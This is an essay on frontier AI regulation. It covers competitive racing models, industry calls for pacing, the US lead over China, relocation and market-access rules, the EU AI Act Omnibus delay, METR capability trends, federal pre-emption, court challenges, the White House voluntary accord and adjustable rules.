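The models also differ on whether companies should know how their rivals are doing. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if both know each other's ability, because a leader with a close rival takes more risks to stay ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, secrecy is harmful because the longer a company can hide an internal model, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. The results differ partly because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react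 to what they see.

In another model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), faster detection can tempt a company to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by inspecting each company's internal AI models and telling the other companies only whether that company is complying, not how capable its models are.

Competition can also make companies too slow to release AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that companies may release AI prematurely to gain a first-mover advantage, or delay to learn from rivals' experiments. A release gate would correct premature releases but could make the delays worse.

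### Support for slowing down from inside the industry

Some people who run and work for frontier developers say they want a slowdown that includes their rivals. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

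That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the AI Futures Project, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

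These statements fit the payoff table, in which both companies earn more when a law binds them equally, but they don't show that the companies would accept a particular law. The letter calls for tools that would make pacing possible, which is a smaller request than a binding limit. Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. A limit on research by those companies would address that concern better than a costly licence that kept new companies out.

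Companies may also need a law because competition rules restrict what they can agree to among themselves. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord sets no limit on the speed of development, but Gan notes that even its safety meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

### Would domestic limits hand the lead to China?

An American law could apply equally to every American developer and still leave Chinese companies unrestricted. Critics of the Sanders and Casar bill, including the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argue that limits like these would give China the lead. This objection is strongest against rules that slow capability research. It is weaker against rules such as a ban on detecting workers' emotions, which would hardly help a Chinese company train a better frontier model.

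The AI Futures Project argues that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down for a while. It puts the lead at about four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of Chinese companies' progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. If China came close to overtaking the United States, the United States could speed up again.

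These estimates come from a group that favours slowing down, but an independent measure gives a similar lead. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of between four and 14 months. The estimate of a year to catch up is harder to check, because nobody has seen how Chinese companies would perform without new American models to learn from.

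How much Chinese companies depend on American work may matter more than the exact size of the American lead. Suppose the lead is six months and a law halves the speed of American development. If Chinese companies keep their present pace, they catch up in a year. If their pace also halves without American help, the gap stays at six months. The actual outcome would probably fall between these two, since American companies would still produce some new work to copy.

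In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays the endpoint by no more than 12 months reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. Without that limit, the risk could fall to 6 percent. These rough estimates leave out foreign rivals and rest on the AI Futures Project's own example.

The AI Futures Project also argues that racing may not preserve the lead, because American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government. If Larkfield develops a much stronger model in June and Chinese spies copy it in July, Larkfield has gained a one-month lead and made the race more dangerous. Slowing down while improving security could leave a longer lead when it matters most. However, this works only if security improves, which a limit on capability research does not guarantee.

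*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that deregulation gives no lasting advantage because AI capabilities spread so quickly that performance gaps close within months. But if gaps close that fast, a country that slows down could also lose its lead within months. Even a short lead could be valuable if the leading country's AI were already speeding up AI research.

China might also impose limits, since it has its own reasons to want AI development to be safe and already requires some public services to pass a check before release. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, which is a reason to expect that restraint by one country would lead to some restraint by the other. In a model from RAND, a US research organisation, however, countries continue to have an incentive to speed up. A government should therefore plan for the possibility that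 China does not reciprocate.

The hardest part of that plan is deciding when to speed up again. The United States would have to judge Chinese progress from released models, although stronger ones might exist in secret. A law could relax its limits automatically if tests showed the American lead falling below, say, three months. American developers would have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, so the government would need to run the tests itself. The AI Futures Project expects domestic limits to provide at most a year or so of extra time, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

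### Moving abroad

A developer could also try to escape a domestic law by leaving the country. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) notes that burdensome rules may lead companies to relocate, which puts jurisdictions in competition. Jensen and colleagues warn that countries may regulate too little to outcompete their rivals.

Some parts of a company can move abroad more easily than others. Larkfield could set up a new parent company abroad within weeks and rent foreign chips almost as quickly. Its researchers would need visas, and some would refuse to go. Building a data centre abroad to replace its 100,000 chips would require roughly 100 megawatts of power, which can take years to arrange. Larkfield couldn't move its customers.

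A law that applies to everyone who sells in a country is much harder to escape than one that applies only to companies based there. The EU AI Act covers developers that put models on the EU market, wherever the developers are based. In 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by moving their headquarters.

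The larger a market is, the more expensive the rules its government can impose before companies leave. Suppose Larkfield's annual revenue is $15 billion from American customers and $6 billion from European ones, and half of each is profit before research costs. A spending floor that covers the whole company would cost it $4.6 billion a year. If only the EU imposed the floor, Larkfield would save money by leaving and giving up its $3 billion of European profit. If only the United States imposed it, Larkfield would comply, because leaving would cost $7.5 billion. A testing rule that cost $100 million would be worth obeying in either market.

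Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe several times.

| Product | What happened in the EU |
|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after Google opened it to most of the world, following questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after its American launch; Apple had blamed EU competition law |
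| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, nearly three months after its American launch |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Meta withheld them in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, and the licence for Llama 4 in 2025 still excluded EU companies and residents |

In most of these cases the company brought the product to Europe within months, which suggests that it wanted the market more than it disliked the rules. Meta gave the Llama models away, so it lost little revenue by withholding them. The stated objections concerned privacy law, competition law or regulation in general. A costly minimum spending requirement would be a harder test of whether companies would stay.

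Rules on market access also do little to constrain a developer that doesn't need to sell anything yet. If Larkfield moved its capability research to a country without limits and used its best models only internally, a ban on sales would give it no reason to stop. Governments could gain some control over such a company by restricting its access to chips. Belfield proposes an agreement under which only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. Many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies, while each item covered by international nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. Larkfield could still move to a country outside the agreement, but it would struggle to buy the chips for its next model there.

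## Keeping the rules in force as AI advances and politics shift

A company that can't avoid a safety law by moving abroad may still avoid it by waiting. Legislators can postpone the law, Congress can override it if it is a state law, and a court can strike it down. AI can also change so much that the law no longer covers the systems it was written to address.

### Europe's delay

On 2 August 2026, companies in the EU were due to start meeting the AI Act's duties for stand-alone *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus amendments took effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the amendments, delays these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of another product, such as a medical device, it moves the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August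 2028.

The regulation's preamble explains that late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities would have made compliance much more expensive. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) adds the aim of making Europe more competitive. The late standards were a real problem, because a company can't easily show that its hiring software meets an unfinished standard. But most member states had missed their deadline for naming authorities, so the governments that approved the delay had helped to make it necessary.

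The Omnibus kept the duties on general-purpose models, and DLA Piper stresses that it does not suspend the AI Act. Developers must still document these models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Frontier developers therefore got no extra time to meet these duties. From December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

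For high-risk systems, the delay can last longer than 16 months. If a company puts a type of system on the market before the duties begin, that type is exempt until the company significantly changes its design. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could sell it unchanged for years without meeting the duties. It would have a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that would count as a significant change.

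### How far AI moves during a delay

METR tracks the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a delay of *d* months, it would grow by a factor of

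2^(*d*/3.6)

The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, that length would double about 4.4 times during a 16-month delay, growing 22-fold to about 590 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks. A 12-month delay would allow tenfold growth.

The growth rate is more certain than the task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent change in either direction would put growth over 16 months between 16-fold and 31-fold. But a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

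The measure mainly covers software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models do worse when success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

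Equal growth in task length doesn't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 22-fold increase in task length is therefore a poor guide to how much more dangerous AI becomes. Besides, the duties the EU postponed mostly concern ordinary products.

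The trend matters more for laws that define AI systems by what they can do. Suppose a legislature had restricted any model that could complete eight-hour software tasks in March 2025. The best models could then complete tasks of about one hour, so the rule would have covered no model on the market. By late 2026 it would have covered the leading public models, whether or not they were dangerous.

### Overriding state laws

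The American statutes written specifically for frontier developers are state laws, so Congress could override them all with one national law, which is called *pre-emption*. In 2025, House Republicans tried to add a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban 99 to 1 after objections from both parties and from Republican governors, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Attempts to attach the ban to later bills also failed.

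President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he directed the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also directed the Department of Commerce to identify burdensome state laws and set conditions that could cost those states some federal broadband grants.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes, and regulations that Congress has authorised can override one. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and has contested every federal attempt since the executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

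A lawsuit can still put pressure on a state. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined the case, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. It argued that companies could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race and sex into account, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that dropped many of the disputed provisions. The lawsuit may have contributed, but industry had criticised the law from the start, and the state had already delayed it.

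The main attempt in Congress in 2026 to override state AI laws was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. It would override them for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The override would cover any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but would exempt generally applicable laws and activities after deployment. Bullock notes that no existing pre-emption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so it is uncertain how courts would read it. The table gives the most likely results under the June wording.

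| State rule | Likely effect of the June draft |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's similar law | Overridden |
| The spending floor and research cap in California's SB 27 | Probably overridden if they limit how developers train and test models |
| SB 27's waiting period before research use | Unclear, because it depends on whether internal use counts as deployment |
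| Illinois's ban on AI therapy | Probably survives, because it regulates a service |
| Ordinary negligence and consumer-protection law | Survives, because it applies to everyone |

The Next Web reported that Anthropic's October draft bill would also override some state laws, in a clause the company later called "not precise enough". An imprecise clause can weaken state laws even if courts eventually read it narrowly. If California sued Larkfield, Larkfield could first argue that the federal law blocked the case, and the two sides might litigate that question for a year before anyone examined what Larkfield had done.

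### The case for one national standard

National rules make particular sense for a spending floor. If California required Larkfield to use 25 percent of its compute for safety, the company would have less compute for customers and other research everywhere, although people in other states had no vote on the rule. States might also define safety research differently. If New York counted training from human feedback as safety research while California counted it as capability research, Larkfield would have to classify every project twice.

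Bullock argues that the federal government also has far more money and expertise for the work. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but its law does not explicitly authorize any agency to define those standards for AI. xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a safety framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. The federal draft would let the Department of Commerce set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

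These arguments support a good federal law, but the ten-year ban of 2025 would have replaced the state laws with almost nothing. The state laws have also been useful as trials, since the federal draft copies some of SB 53's disclosure rules almost word for word. Bullock would accept a federal law that overrides only the state laws it actually replaces. Congress could also set a national minimum and let states go further, as it does with the minimum wage. That would protect people in states with no AI law, but it would not give companies a single set of rules.

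### Challenges in court

Free speech has been the most successful ground for challenging AI laws so far. A federal court blocked parts of Montana's law on election deepfakes, and in August 2025 another struck down a California law on deceptive election material. But in May 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

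A case about social media may matter more for frontier developers. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could make the same argument against a duty to explain why it considers its model safe. The argument would be weaker against a duty to report how many chips it uses, because courts more readily let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts.

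A spending floor mostly controls what a company does with its chips, so free speech is a weak objection unless the law also makes the company publish its research. A ban on releasing model weights is more vulnerable to that objection. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion. Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because they are billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument or an instruction.

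Companies can also argue that a state is interfering with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. By that reasoning, California can probably set conditions for AI sold in the state. It would have more trouble limiting research that Larkfield does at a Texas data centre on a model the company has never sold. The state's best argument might be that the managers who assign the chips work in California.

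Since a 2022 Supreme Court ruling, federal agencies have also needed clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic importance. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. If Congress told an agency only to "promote safe AI", courts would almost certainly reject a 25 percent spending floor set by that agency. A statute that let the agency set a floor between 5 and 25 percent for companies above a stated size would be much safer in court. For the same reason, Bullock wants Congress to write enforcement powers into the Great American AI Act itself.

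### Promises in place of law

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

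- internal controls that monitor what a model can do, whether it is aligned, and whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices.

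The same day, a Republican objection blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill to make reviews of AI models mandatory. Warner promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). Talks on a bipartisan bill had already stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Defenders of the accord see it as a way to make companies responsible for safety without slowing them down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Trump's adviser David Sacks as saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang said safety is how companies earn trust. The accord also has some practical advantages over a law. It needed no vote in Congress, covers models during training as well as after release, and leaves room for later legislation. Amodei called it only "a start".

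These advantages depend on the companies keeping their word and on outsiders being able to check. The government's voluntary programme for testing new models shows how hard checking can be. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the programme's framework, which the administration had kept confidential. Without it, the public can't tell what the companies have agreed to, let alone whether they are doing it.

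Anthropic had already shown how easily a company can withdraw a promise. In 2023 it committed to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause, arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

That argument has some force, but every signer of the accord faces the same pressure, and competition could lead any of them to withdraw. A legal duty would bind their rivals too, provided that the law set a minimum itself rather than relying, as much of SB 53 does, on promises that a developer can revise.

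### Rules that can be updated

Legislators can let a regulator change a rule's numbers without a new law. The EU AI Act, for example, lets the Commission amend its compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

How often the regulator should update the compute threshold depends on how quickly it goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a threshold that is right in January would be almost three times too high a year later, but only about 30 percent too high after three months. A regulator that can act only once a year could set the threshold in January at the level it expects to need in December, though this would cover some harmless models in the meantime.

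Regulators can also use this kind of power to loosen rules. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to decide by August 2027 where other product laws already give enough protection to replace some of the AI Act's duties. A legislature that worries about this could let the regulator tighten a threshold on its own but require a vote to relax it. But a regulator might then hesitate to tighten a rule because it couldn't easily correct a mistake.

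An automatic trigger changes a rule when a set event occurs. The Commission first proposed one for the postponed high-risk duties, which would have started after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that stand-alone systems would have had six months from that confirmation and AI in products 12 months, with final dates in case the standards never came. The final law keeps only those final dates, as the Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows. Companies now know exactly when to prepare, but finishing the standards early no longer brings the duties forward.

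A trigger could also be tied to AI's abilities. For example, a spending floor might rise from 5 to 15 percent when models can complete 100-hour tasks. If METR's measure of task length were off by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, the floor could rise more than four months early or late. That is much better than waiting years for a vote. But developers would gain from a low score, so the law would need independent testers and a fixed date by which the floor would rise whatever the scores.

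Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a rule. They suit exemptions and overrides better than protections, because opponents of an expiring protection only have to block its renewal. The US ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. Under the three-year limit in the Great American AI Act, by contrast, states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing. Even so, at METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double ten times in three years, a thousandfold increase.

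A pilot tests a rule at low cost before it applies in full. A pilot spending floor of 5 percent, for example, would show whether two auditors classify the same projects in the same way. But a pilot has to finish early enough to affect the rule. The AI Act requires member states to set up *regulatory sandboxes*, where companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The Omnibus moved the deadline for setting them up to August 2027, only four months before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin. Regulators and companies in some sandboxes will therefore have little time to learn how to apply those duties.

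### After the November elections

In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president opposed regulation. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe have become possible. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, perhaps partly because investors feared stricter rules.

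Congress now looks unlikely to preempt state laws without replacing them, because Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote. They could offer companies a single national standard in return for binding duties. Trump can veto any such bill, so a strong law would still need either his signature or enough Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority in both chambers that overrides a veto. Congressional investigations need neither, so from January Democratic committee chairs could demand the government's unpublished testing framework and question the accord's signers under oath about whether their four layers of oversight exist.
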